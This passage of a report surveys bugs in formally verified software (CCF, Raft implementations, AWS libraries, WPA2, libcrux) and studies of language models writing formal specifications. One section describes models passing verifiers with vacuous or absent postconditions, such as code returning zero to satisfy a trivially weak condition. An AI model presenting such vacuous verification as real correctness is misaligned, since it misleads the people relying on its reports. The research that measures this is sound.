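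CCF's consensus protocol is based on Raft. In Raft, the leader adds each request to its log and copies it to the other servers, called followers. Once a majority of servers have the entry, it is *committed*, and the system must never lose or change it. Raft divides time into numbered *terms*, with at most one leader in each. CCF had changed enough of these rules that the published proofs about Raft did not apply to it.

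Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, described how their team wrote a specification of 1,134 lines for about 2,200 lines of C++ and then connected the two by *trace validation*. While the ordinary tests run, the code records what each server does. A tool then checks whether the specification allows a run that matches the record. If $T$ is the set of behaviours that fit the record and $S$ the set that the specification allows, the check is

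$$T \cap S \neq \emptyset.$$

If no behaviour fits both the specification and the recording, then one of them or the code is wrong, and someone has to find out which. The team spent about two engineer-months on this work and changed the consensus specification 107 times. Some violations of CCF's safety properties existed only in the specification, while others existed only in the code, so checking the specification alone could not have found them. Different people had written the specification and the code, and they had different ideas of how the protocol worked.

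The work exposed six serious bugs in the code or design. The team fixed all of them before they affected users.

| Fault in CCF | What could happen | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Counted votes across the old and new groups of servers together, instead of requiring a majority in each | Two leaders in the same term | Model checking for 48 hours on a 128-core machine |
| Omitted one of Raft's conditions for committing entries from earlier terms | Loss of committed entries | Comparing the code with the specification |
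| Let a leader commit entries after a follower had refused them | Entries counted as committed too early | Trace validation, then simulation |
| Let an outdated message trigger a rollback | A follower deletes committed entries | Trace validation |
| Let a follower confirm entries beyond those it had just received | The leader believes that the follower has entries it lacks | Investigating the previous bug |
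| Let a departing server stop taking part too early | The system stops for good | Simulation, after the team had made the specification more realistic |

The third bug first appeared as a small mismatch between the specification and the code. A leader keeps a number for each follower, recording how much of the log they share. When a follower refused new entries, the specification left this number unchanged, but the code could lower it. The team changed one line of the specification to match the code, and a simulation then found a sequence of 34 states that broke one of the protocol's main safety properties. A 150-line test confirmed that the running code had the same fault.

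Changing the specification to match faulty code lets an error like seL4's PageGetAddress fault pass a proof. CCF's developers avoided this outcome because they had also written down general properties, such as the rule that no two servers may commit different entries at the same position, and the altered specification contradicted one of them. seL4 had no comparable property constraining the length of the reply.

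CCF's existing tests had already triggered the fourth bug, but their assertions were too weak to detect it. The vote-counting bug had done no harm in production only because operators happened to add and remove servers one at a time. The first fix for the second bug was faulty but also passed testing, and simulation revealed the fault months later.

The CCF team specified that a read-only request must reflect every earlier write that the system has confirmed and committed, and the model checker found a counterexample in four seconds. A leader that the other nodes have replaced can return old data until it detects the change. As with IronFleet, the code did not change. The team decided to keep this behaviour, which is acceptable for most applications, and to state it more clearly so that users would know what to expect.

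Howard and colleagues also disputed two bugs that other researchers had reported in Diego Ongaro's standard TLA+ specification of Raft. They considered both to be common modelling patterns that someone comparing the specification with code can allow for. For example, the specification of CCF had separate steps for learning about a new term and handling the message that announced it, while the code did both at once. The team combined the two steps for the comparison and did not count the difference as an error.

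### Tests of Raft implementations in 2026

Raft has a TLA+ specification, a detailed implementation guide and a machine-checked proof of the protocol. In 2026 Lim and two colleagues at Antithesis reported bugs in every Raft implementation they had tested, including HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft. Antithesis sells automated testing, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. It published details only for HashiCorp Raft, but included the test program so others can check that part.

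The test runs three servers and sends them random commands. Each server combines every command it applies into a running fingerprint of its history. If two servers have applied the same number of commands but have different fingerprints, they have diverged. Network disturbances alone caused servers to diverge. In one log, all three servers applied the same first 243 commands, and then one applied a different 244th command from the other two.

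The most serious of the three HashiCorp bugs involved *heartbeats*, the messages a leader sends to show that it is still active. Suppose servers A and B lose contact with each other but can both reach C.

1. A stands for election in term 5, and C votes for it. The vote is slow to arrive.
2. B stands in term 6, gets C's vote and becomes leader.
3. C's old vote reaches A, which now believes that it leads term 5.
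4. A client sends A a request, and A's main thread starts to write a log entry.
5. Before it finishes, B's heartbeat reaches A. A separate thread handles it immediately and sets A's term to 6.
6. A's main thread labels the entry with term 6 and sends it out, although the leader of term 6 is B.

B may create a different entry for the same position in the same term. Raft depends on this never happening, so the servers cannot distinguish the two entries and can commit both.

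In the TLA+ specification, each server finishes one step before it starts the next, so no heartbeat can arrive halfway through step 4. HashiCorp's developers had moved heartbeats to a separate thread, presumably to avoid unnecessary elections. The specification was correct for the system it described, but the code no longer matched that system.

The other two bugs involved features that the TLA+ specification leaves out. One is the transfer of leadership. If the transfer failed at the wrong moment, a marker stayed set on the old leader, and if that server later became leader again, it refused all requests until someone restarted it. The other is the copying of a complete snapshot to a server that has fallen far behind. The Raft paper requires the receiving server's outdated log to be discarded. HashiCorp Raft did not do this, so the server could reject everything that followed and receive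 new snapshots forever.

Nobody had proved that HashiCorp's code met the specification, so none of this is evidence against machine-checked proofs of code. It does show that a correct specification guarantees little about code that people write from it by hand. Verdi's developers proved that their version of Raft met its specification, and Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in it. But none of the three verified systems was multithreaded, so their results don't show whether a proof would have caught the problem in HashiCorp's heartbeat handling. A proof that also treated each server's steps as indivisible would have accepted that code.

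## Verified libraries in use: Amazon's C code and cryptography

IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar were research prototypes, but companies also verify code that they ship. Amazon Web Services (AWS) verifies aws-c-common, a C library of lists, buffers, hash tables and other basics that supports much of its other software, including an encryption toolkit. AWS has published the proofs and reruns them whenever someone changes the code.

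Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year moving these proofs to a second verifier. Their paper, *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), reports no new bugs in the library but several in its specifications.

### Proofs that look like unit tests

The library has 169 proofs, which cover more than 20,000 lines of code. Each is a short C program that checks one function. It sets up the inputs, states what the function may assume about them, calls the function and asserts what must be true afterwards. This is much the same as a unit test, except that the inputs are left open, so an index into a list, for example, can be any number.

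AWS checks the proofs with CBMC, a *bounded model checker*. Like ESBMC, the tool used on Arm's firmware, it turns C code into formulas for a solver. It follows each loop for only a limited number of iterations, so a successful check may cover only lists or buffers up to a certain size.

These specifications are ordinary C, so developers can read them easily but can also make any of the usual C mistakes in them. Priya and colleagues quoted a paper about Tokeneer: "Writing specifications can be as error-prone as writing programs".

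The second verifier, SeaHorn, is also a bounded model checker, but it analyses the code as an ordinary compiler processes it. All 169 proofs worked in SeaHorn after some adaptation. The researchers also adapted 153 of them for KLEE, which explores a program's possible paths, and 146 for a random-testing tool.

### A buffer with capacity but no memory

A byte buffer in aws-c-common has a pointer to some memory, a capacity (how many bytes fit) and a length (how many are in use). A valid buffer must point to at least as much memory as its capacity, but the validity condition in the specification required only as much as the buffer's length. A buffer with length 0, capacity 100 and no memory therefore counted as valid.

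Every properly built buffer also meets this weaker condition, so the unit tests that used it never failed. The proofs used it for both inputs and outputs. A condition that is too weak only makes the function handle more cases when applied to inputs, but when applied to outputs it would let a faulty function return a broken buffer. Broken buffers did not arise as inputs in the proofs because other assumptions ensured that the memory existed.

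Priya and colleagues first assumed that `malloc` never fails, as CompCert does, and SeaHorn warned that some assertions had become unreachable. When they allowed `malloc` to fail, one of the proofs failed, and the counterexample led them to the faulty condition. It had been in the code for at least two years.

### A check on a path that never runs

Another error was in the proof for a function that swaps two entries in a priority queue. The paper gives a simplified version:

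`if (a < b - 5 && a >= b + 5) assert(c > 0);`

No number is both less than b − 5 and at least b + 5, so the program never reaches the assertion. The real proof had the same fault. It used "and" instead of "or", which disabled a comparison between two lists. This check was vacuous because it could not run. The photo check in Chapar was also vacuous, although it did run, because it could not fail.

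SeaHorn exposed it through *vacuity detection*, which looks for assertions that no execution can reach. CBMC's coverage report, which lists the lines a check has exercised, had also shown that the comparison never ran, but nobody seems to have noticed.

### A stand-in that forgot to count

To keep a proof fast, AWS sometimes replaces a function that the code calls with a simplified stand-in. One stand-in, for the function that deletes an entry from a hash table, did not reduce the table's entry count.

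The missing line hid a second error. The proof's starting conditions did not require the recorded count to match the number of occupied slots. Suppose a table starts with three occupied slots and a recorded count of one, and the program deletes everything in it.

| Step | Count with the real function | Count with the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| First deletion | 0 | 1 |
| Second deletion | −1 | 1 |
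| Third deletion | −2 | 1 |

With the stand-in, the count never became negative, so the proof passed. When Priya and colleagues put the real function back, the count became negative and the proof failed. The real function was correct, but the stand-in was faulty, and so were the starting conditions, which allowed a table that should not exist.

### Why coverage reports were not enough

AWS had recommended code review and coverage reports as safeguards against bad specifications. But lines can go unused for good reasons, so a coverage report has no obvious passing score and someone has to interpret every gap, which is how the disabled comparison survived. Coverage could not have revealed the other two errors, because one was a wrong variable in a line that ran and the other was a missing line.

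Vacuity detection gives a clearer warning, but the compiler sometimes interfered with it by duplicating assertions, which caused false alarms, or by deleting unreachable ones before SeaHorn could examine them. Priya and colleagues considered the second problem unsolved.

Their appendix lists further errors in the specifications. One proof concerned a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an overflow if the result is too large. Its assertion tested whether *adding* the numbers would overflow. To save time, AWS had restricted one of the numbers to 0 or the largest possible value, and the assertion happened to hold for those two values. It fails without the restriction because, for example, multiplying $2^{33}$ by itself overflows but adding it to itself does not.

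AWS corrected the assertion, but the corrected proof checks none of the code that AWS ships. When CBMC analyses the library, the build replaces the multiplication function with one of CBMC's own operations. The new assertion uses the same operation, so the proof compares that operation with itself.

A similar substitution hid a fault in a library function that tests whether a block of memory contains only zeros. The function reads the memory in a way that the C standard does not allow, so a compiler may reorder the reads and the function can give the wrong answer. CBMC did not check this code because the build replaced it with other code. Priya and colleagues did not know whether the fault affected production software. The fault seems inconsistent with their statement that they had found no new bugs in the library.

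The report about the byte buffer had the largest effect at AWS. It raised a wider question about how the proofs should model `malloc`. AWS then reviewed all its CBMC-based proofs and found and fixed many more problems. The disabled comparison in the priority queue was still there when the paper came out.

The researchers also strengthened some specifications. AWS's proof for the function that returns the first item of a linked list built a whole list of limited length. The new proof builds only the first item and gives it a "next" pointer that may be invalid. If the function followed that pointer, SeaHorn would report a memory error. A successful proof therefore shows that the function never looks past the first item, so the result holds for lists of any length. The new proof also fails if the function alters the list, an error the old proof could have missed.

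### The Wi-Fi proof that left out installing the key

AWS's specification errors mostly did no harm because the code was right. An omission from a proof about Wi-Fi had wider consequences. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof about the *four-way handshake* in WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks. The proof covered the protocol's design, not any particular program. In 2017 *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, by Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven, described a flaw in WPA2, and the proof's omission turned out to matter for nearly every device.

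In the handshake, a device and a Wi-Fi access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. The device then encrypts each packet with the key and a packet number. The packet number serves as a *nonce*, a value that must never occur twice with the same key. The attack works like this:

1. The device receives the third message, installs the key and starts numbering its packets.
2. The attacker blocks the device's reply, so the access point sends the third message again.
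3. The device installs the same key again, which resets the packet number.
4. The device encrypts new packets with numbers it has already used.

The key and packet number determine a stream of bits $k$, and the device combines this stream with the packet using the exclusive-or operation, $\oplus$. If two packets $p_1$ and $p_2$ use the same stream, an eavesdropper can cancel it out:

$$(p_1 \oplus k) \oplus (p_2 \oplus k) = p_1 \oplus p_2.$$

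Anyone who knows or can guess one packet can then work out the other.

The 2005 proof established that the key stays secret and that each side confirms the other's identity. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that both properties still hold during the attack, since the attacker never learns the key. The proof did not cover when or how many times a device should install the key. In this report's terms, the specification was incomplete because it accepted a protocol in which devices install the same key twice. Real devices did this, so the error was not dormant. They could fix the problem by refusing to reinstall a key already in use.

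Proof work can influence a protocol more before it becomes a standard. *Project Everest* (2025), a retrospective by a team that built verified security software, reports that the team's analysis of TLS 1.3, the protocol behind secure websites, exposed several problems in the draft standard. The drafters fixed them before the standard became final.

### Thirteen faults in libcrux and related libraries

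Project Everest also produced HACL*, and some of its developers' later work went into libcrux, the Cryspen library at the centre of the 2026 dispute over what counts as a bug in verified code. Cryspen implements new algorithms in Rust and uses a tool called hax to translate the code into F*, where it can prove properties of the code. These algorithms include ML-KEM, for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both are standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

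The dispute grew out of a bug from November 2025. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux generated different keys and signatures from the same seed on two kinds of Arm computer. Some Arm processors lack an instruction that speeds up the SHA-3 hash function, and the code libcrux used instead passed the wrong arguments. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) confirms that the bug caused "incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures" and that version 0.0.4 fixed it.

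Symbolic Software then published further findings. Some versions of its posts call Cryspen "CE Labs". Symbolic Software has a commercial interest in such findings, because it sells security audits and in May 2026 released a competitor to one of the libraries it had criticised. But readers can check most of its claims against public code, and independent advisories confirm several of them.

Kobeissi counted thirteen faults, which the table sorts by location. HPKE is a standard method for encrypting messages to someone's public key.

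| Fault | Where it was | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement for a missing Arm instruction used the wrong arguments | Shim | Wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures |
| Ed25519 key generation altered the random seed | Shim | Keys have 5 fewer random bits |
| Code around AES-GCM decryption did not handle errors | Shim | One malformed message crashes the program |
| Versions for different platforms disagreed about byte order | Other unverified code | Decryption failures in the messaging app Signal |
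| ECDSA signatures lacked a step that Bitcoin requires | Other unverified code | Anyone can turn one valid signature into another |
| HPKE code accepted an all-zero shared secret | Other unverified code | A malicious public key makes encryption keys predictable |
| HPKE's message counter could return to zero | Other unverified code | Nonces repeat after about 4.3 billion messages |
| ML-DSA verification used too high a limit | Other unverified code | Accepts some signatures it should reject |
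| ML-DSA verification did not check the last in a series of counts | Other unverified code | Accepts some signatures it should reject |
| ML-KEM decompression used the wrong rounding constant | Specification | None on running code |
| ML-KEM encryption left out a conversion | Specification | None on running code |
| A statement about 12-bit numbers gave the wrong range | Proof | None reported |
| Multiplication squared one number and ignored the other | Specification of processor instructions | None on running code |

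All the known effects on users came from unverified code, some of it central. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports that Cryspen's build checked proofs for 27 ML-DSA modules, mostly low-level arithmetic and encoding. The build did not check proofs for the main routines for signing, verifying signatures and generating keys.

One of the ML-DSA faults was a vacuous check in running code. A signature contains a list of numbers, and the verifier must reject it if any of them is too large. At one of the standard's security levels, the limit is 130,994, but the code used 262,066 because someone had doubled part of the formula. The signature's encoding cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything. A dishonest signer could therefore produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other software rejected. RustSec's *Incorrect Check of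 Signer Response Norm During Verification* (2026), an advisory from the Rust community's security database, confirms that versions up to 0.0.7 had the fault.

### The wrong constant and the running code

ML-KEM saves space by compressing numbers between 0 and 3,328 to $d$ bits. Decompression scales a compressed number $y$ back up and rounds the result:

$$\mathrm{Decompress}_d(y) = \left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor.$$

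The term $2^{d-1}$ is half the divisor, and adding it before dividing rounds to the nearest whole number. Cryspen's specification instead added 1,664, which is the right constant for *compression*, where the divisor is 3,329. The author had apparently copied it. With $d = 4$ and $y = 1$, the correct answer is 208, but the specification gave 312.

The formulas in the specification and the standard disagree on every input when $d$ is 1, 4, 5 or 10. When $d = 11$, which ML-KEM also uses, they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0 and 1. Symbolic Software's statement that the two "disagree on every input" is therefore wrong for $d = 11$.

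The error did not affect users. The Rust code, which Symbolic Software itself quotes, uses the correct constant, and the compiled library does not include the specification.

The other ML-KEM specification error involved the *number-theoretic transform*, which converts polynomials into a form that is faster to multiply. Encryption has to convert the product back before adding ordinary polynomials to it, and the specification omitted this step for one part of the ciphertext. The Rust code and the English comment above it both included the step, but the code's formal postcondition repeated the specification's mistake.

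The false proof statement, another copying error, was that numbers decoded from 12 bits always fit into a single bit, although they can be as large as 4,095. A developer had added it in a change meant to replace unproved placeholders with real proofs. The default build skipped this slow module, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that checked it.

The multiplication error is harder to assess. To reason about AVX2, a set of fast instructions on Intel-compatible processors, Cryspen wrote a function that should return $x \times y$ but returned $x \times x$. The F* files hide this definition from the solver and give the solver unproved rules for correct multiplication, such as that anything times zero is zero. Symbolic Software concluded that the solver would accept incorrect code. The definition contradicts the rules, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. But a proof that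 uses only the rules doesn't depend on the wrong definition, and its post gives no example of faulty code that passes. The error looks more like a dormant specification bug, similar to the wrong register lists in CompCert.

A later bug, described in PT Security's advisory *PT-2026-41337* (May 2026), could matter more to the argument about verified code. A mistake in libcrux's AVX2 version of ML-DSA verification allowed an attacker who had generated a malicious key to make libcrux accept an invalid signature. The advisory does not say whether the faulty function had a proof. If it had a completed proof of correctness, the proof should have ruled out this fault in the running code, unless the specification was wrong too.

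### Cryspen's reply and the record of HACL*

Cryspen published its reply on 12 February 2026, a week after the first critical post. Bhargavan took responsibility for the Arm bug, which was in code that did not run on the machines used to test it. Cryspen stressed that libcrux was still in pre-release, that only some of its modules had proofs, and that it was revising the documentation to state the guarantees more precisely. It also said that every change had to pass verification again before being accepted, which is hard to reconcile with a build that skipped slow modules by default.

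The reply mentioned only two of the faults known by then and left out those in the HPKE library. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post that sides firmly with Kobeissi.

HACL* has a longer record. Firefox, Linux, Python and the WireGuard VPN all use verified code from Project Everest. HACL* has about 245,000 lines of F* and related source, from which tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of unverified C connect the generated code to different platforms.

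Bhargavan described two kinds of bug from the library's nine years of use. The developers twice found errors in the specifications. Most of the reported bugs, though, were errors that users found in the unverified C, which makes up a little over 1% of the code. Some were in code that handles byte order on platforms the project did not test. Bhargavan did not give a total number of bugs.

To fix the two specification errors in HACL*, the developers had to change the code as well as the proofs, whereas in libcrux only the specification was wrong. The HACL* code had presumably met the wrong specification, so the mistake was in both, as with seL4's PageGetAddress.

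Kobeissi also compared libcrux with AWS's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed considerably in how clearly they documented what the proofs covered and in whether their automated builds ran the proofs. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had raised its count to sixteen vulnerabilities across six Cryspen projects and begun to criticise hax itself.

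### Defects after deployment

Individual disputes show little about how verified software usually fares in use. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2026) found 65 candidate systems through publications and a questionnaire, and surveyed the 32 that were both formally verified and deployed, including CompCert, seL4 and HACL*. They confirmed that 21 of the 32 were still in use or under development.

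Their clearest example of a defect after deployment is CoCon, a website for managing academic conference papers. CoCon's developers proved in Isabelle that its core keeps reviews and discussions from people who should not see them, then built an unverified web application around that core. Two conferences used it, with about 70 and 110 users. During the second, a bug was found in the web interface that made privacy violations possible. This was a shim fault, like the data loss in FSCQ, and it undermined the property that the developers had proved.

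CoCon's web application, which was not verified, took longer to build than the three person-months spent on verification. Its developers did much of the work while the system was already running, so it was the part of CoCon that kept changing.

Some of the survey's other examples concern specifications, such as the contract for removing an entry from a hash table in EiffelBase, a library for the Eiffel programming language. The contract required the entry to be gone and the number of entries to fall by one if the entry had been there. It did not mention the other entries, so a routine could corrupt all of them and still meet the contract. The verified successor, EiffelBase 2, requires the new table to equal the old one without that entry. Most Eiffel programmers still use the original library because their existing code depends on it.

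At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a large team checked the software that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. The team raised about 2,000 comments. None revealed a major problem, but 40% led to further checks or small changes to the specification.

The survey cannot provide a defect rate. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that published accounts usually describe successful projects and that much of their information came from the developers themselves. They also had trouble finding out how the systems had changed after release and whether anyone had verified the changes. Verified code can lose its guarantees when someone modifies it, as Bhargavan noted, so it is unclear how many of the 32 systems still have proofs that match the code people run.

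## Bugs and measured error rates when language models write specifications and proofs

People wrote almost all the specifications described so far. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often language models get specifications wrong, and outsiders have been able to attack lean-zip, a verified program that AI agents built.

### The attack on lean-zip

Kim Morrison, a core developer of Lean, ran the lean-zip project from February to April 2026. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worked on it in about 660 sessions, and the project accepted about 653 sets of changes, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026).

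*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which a separate Claude agent tried to break the program. The agent received the code without the theorems, specifications or documentation, so that it would not learn that proofs existed and give up. Over about 19 hours, it ran 16 fuzzers, which fed malformed inputs to six parts of the library. It also wrote 48 files based on known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, four inputs crashed the program.

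Both faults the agent found come from the same missing check. Each file in a ZIP archive has a header that records its compressed size, and lean-zip's archive reader requested that many bytes of memory without comparing the number with the archive's size. A 156-byte archive could therefore exhaust the program's memory and crash it. The ordinary `unzip` tool checks the recorded size before reserving memory.

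If the header claims the largest possible size, $2^{64}-1$ bytes, Lean's runtime library fails instead. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records, and the sum no longer fits into 64 bits, so it wraps round to a small number:

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and allowed a much larger read into them. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had this bug, so it could affect any Lean program that lets an outsider choose the read size.

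Even someone testing the limits of a proof can misjudge what it covers. The blog post describes the stripped-down program as "purely the verified code", but the program included the archive reader, which no theorem had ever covered.

The attacking agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, with or without theorems, so this is weaker evidence for the specifications than it looks. The agent itself attributed the result to Lean's type system. The checks looked for crashes and memory errors, not wrong output, so a decompressor that misread some valid files could have passed them all.

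The round-trip theorem has since become more general. The version that Lean (2026) published in June replaces the fixed one-gigabyte limit with a maximum output size that the caller chooses.

### Specifications written from a description

*VERINA* (2025) tests models on 189 programming tasks in Lean. A specification passes if its conditions accept correct examples and reject wrong ones. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote passing specifications for 51.0% of the tasks. *VERINA* also asked language models to prove the specifications right, but they could confirm only 3.7% and 1.6% of them, so the evaluation relied mainly on tests.

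*CLEVER* (2025) sets a stricter test on 161 short problems. The model writes a Lean specification from an English description, then has to prove it equivalent to one that a person wrote. In the original experiments, the best result was 3 of the 161 problems solved.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with three newer models working as coding agents. It counted a specification as *valid* if it was a defensible reading of the description, even if it didn't match the human-written one.

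| Model | Valid on the first run | Valid in at least one run | Proved equivalent to the human version on the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 147 (91%) | 159 (99%) | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 136 (84%) | 150 (93%) | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 121 (75%) | 140 (87%) | 34 |

Most of the gap between valid and equivalent came from errors in the human specifications. On Claude's first run, 66 of them contradicted the description or the test cases, while Claude's own specification was at fault in 10 cases, including one where both were wrong. In another 22 cases, the two specifications followed different but defensible readings. After further runs, Sosso and colleagues counted 80 faulty human specifications out of 161. They sent every finding to CLEVER's creators, who accepted them all. Earlier automated testing by another group had flagged only 18 entries, 16 of them for postconditions that were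 too weak.

People got about half of these specifications wrong, while the models got between 9% and 25% wrong on a single attempt. The human figure is better supported. CLEVER confirmed the human errors, whereas the agents themselves judged whether the model-written specifications were valid, and the researchers systematically inspected only Claude's work. The models have also probably seen many of the problems before, because they come from HumanEval, a set of short exercises that has been public since 2021.

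Some researchers now avoid specifications with this kind of history when they test provers. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) uses 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues. It excludes six other groups of tasks because a model derived their specifications from documentation or informal Python programs, or because the specifications came partly from code collected on GitHub.

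### Specifications for code that may be wrong

In CLEVER the model sees no code when it writes the specification. In practice people often want to check an existing program, which may contain a bug. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this case using 903 faulty C programs submitted to programming contests. For each program, three models wrote specifications in ACSL, a specification language for C. They were given the program and the contest problem but were not told that the program was wrong. An automatic verifier then checked the program against the specifications.

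A good specification should make verification fail here, because the program does not do what the problem asks. The results were:

| Outcome | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the problem and exposes the bug | 235 (26%) | 222 (25%) | 219 (24%) |
| Fails verification, but misstates the problem | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Passes because it repeats the program's mistake | 27 | 48 | 36 |
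| Passes because it is too weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Not valid ACSL | 176 | 413 | 390 |
| Could not be classified | 303 | 82 | 116 |

Only about a quarter of the programs got a specification that demonstrably matched the problem. A user would notice most of the failures, because the tool rejects the specification or the proof fails. The failures are harmful when a faulty program passes, which happened for 4% to 9% of the programs. In these cases, the models copied the bug into the specification more often than they wrote a specification that was too weak. Similarly, seL4's code and specification for PageGetAddress contained the same faulty step.

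Wang and colleagues classified the specifications automatically by running up to 40 test cases against each. Human reviewers who checked 150 specifications agreed only moderately with the automatic labels, and they could classify many specifications that the automatic method could not. GPT-5.5's true success rate may therefore be well above 26%. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the figures probably understate what these models can do.

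The same experiment shows why a high pass rate can be misleading. On 500 *correct* programs, 23% of the specifications verified when the models were given only the code, but 18% when they were also given the problem. One problem is to count the cells in a diamond-shaped figure defined step by step, where each step adds all the cells that touch the sides of the previous diamond. The program returns $2n(n-1)+1$. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded at once. Given the problem as well, it wrote a step-by-step definition closer to the original wording. This definition was a better check on the program, but the verifier could not prove that the program agrees with it.

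*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) also finds that most failures are visible. VeriFast is a verifier that needs detailed annotations about memory. The models' specifications mostly failed to compile or did not give the verifier enough to complete a proof, and only a small fraction were self-contradictory.

### Bug reports from real projects

Bug reports are vaguer than contest problems, which describe one program completely, and a fix may involve several functions in a large codebase. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real bug reports from Python projects such as Django. The model was given the report and the code, and had to write a specification of the repaired behaviour and a small program that meets it.

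Three language-model auditors then judged each specification on five properties, and a specification passed only if a majority approved it on every property. The researchers ran the test with three verification tools.

| Why the specification failed | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| It left out part of the behaviour that the report requires | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
| It would reject correct code | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
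| It would accept faulty versions of the functions it covers | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| It excluded inputs that the program must handle | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| It made false assumptions about other functions | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| **Failed at least one of these** | **54.0%** | **40.0%** | **38.6%** |

Omission was by far the most common fault. The specifications were usually right about what they covered but covered too little.

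One of the bug reports concerned a Django function that combines a year, month and day from a web form. An enormous year made Python raise an overflow error that Django did not catch. The correct fix returns "0-0-0" for such a year and text made up of the numbers entered for other invalid dates. Claude's fix caught the error but returned the entered numbers in both cases. Claude's specification did not cover the returned text, so the fix passed verification, but it failed the project's hidden tests. In another run with different instructions, Claude misread the task in the same way.

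In this example, the same misunderstanding produced both the faulty code and the gap in the specification. Fonseca and colleagues had argued that verified components rarely fail, because a failure requires matching mistakes in the code and the specification. That argument is weaker when one model writes both. In the run that included the Django example, 69 of the 498 submissions that passed verification failed the hidden tests.

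More often the patch passed but the specification was still deficient. Averaged over the three tools, 50.5% of the specifications with passing patches failed the audit, compared with 92.3% of those with failing patches. Many of the specifications with passing patches therefore contain dormant bugs. But some of those patches may also be wrong. Ma and colleagues found differences between the model's patch and the human fix in 26.8% of the 500 tasks, even though the patch had passed every hidden test.

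Writing a specification did not help Claude fix more bugs. It resolved 85.0% of the bug reports unaided, and between 83.8% and 85.6% when it wrote its own specification and verified against it. When given a correct specification, it resolved between 94.0% and 96.2%. Part of that gain came from learning which functions to change, since that information alone raised the rate to 88.2%.

The audit's findings are not conclusive, because its judges were language models. Besides reading the specifications, the judges ran trial programs through the verifier and tested the stated assumptions on the real code. In the main audit with Nagini, all three judges agreed on 82% of the specifications. A stronger model later audited the specifications without seeing the patches or their test results, and its verdicts predicted which patches would fail. Patches failed the hidden tests 22.3% of the time when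 it rejected the specification, compared with 2.1% when it accepted the specification. But the judges in the main audit knew the human fix and the names of the hidden tests, which the model that wrote the specification did not, so some of the omissions may be details that nobody could have inferred from the bug report.

The newer Opus 4.8 failed far more often here than Opus 4.6 did on CLEVER, most likely because the tasks differ. Each CLEVER problem describes one function, whereas a model given a bug report has to work out which functions matter and what each should do.

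### Verified programs with nothing to verify

A model can also get a program through a verifier without stating any requirement. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt another team's system, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and tools translate it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming exercises.

On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For these, Dafny checked properties such as termination, but not whether the programs compute the right answer. On LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark, about 89% of the accepted programs had no postcondition.

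The prompt caused this, not the model. Its worked example showed a routine without a postcondition, followed by test cases that Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. The 94.7% therefore shows how little "verified" can mean, but it doesn't measure how badly Opus 4.7 writes specifications when asked to.

Vempaty and colleagues found a related problem in an early version of their system, which keeps the specification in a separate file. In about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted, no postcondition referred to that file. In one component, the postcondition required a result of at least zero, and the model wrote code that returned zero. Gerhart and Yelowitz had told testers to imagine absurd programs of this kind.

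The finished system rejects such components and checks each program against the examples in the problem description before outputting it in Rust. Even so, 11.48% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust exercises, and 14.82% on another. The obvious explanation is that the specifications do not capture the intended behavior, though the researchers caution that a failed test does not prove this, since the translation from Dafny to Rust or the tests themselves could also be wrong.

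### Asking the callers what a function should do

A model that specifies a function by reading its code tends to include the bugs in the specification. In *FM-Agent*, Ding, Wang and Chen (2026) tried to avoid this by deriving each specification from the code that uses the function. Their specifications are in ordinary English, so the results concern model-written specifications but not formal proofs.

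The tool, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, works from the top of a program downwards:

1. It describes what the program's entry functions should do, using their code and background documents such as the C language standard.
2. For every function that they call, it writes down what the caller supplies and what it expects back.
3. It merges the expectations of all the callers into one specification for the function, then moves on to the functions that this one calls.
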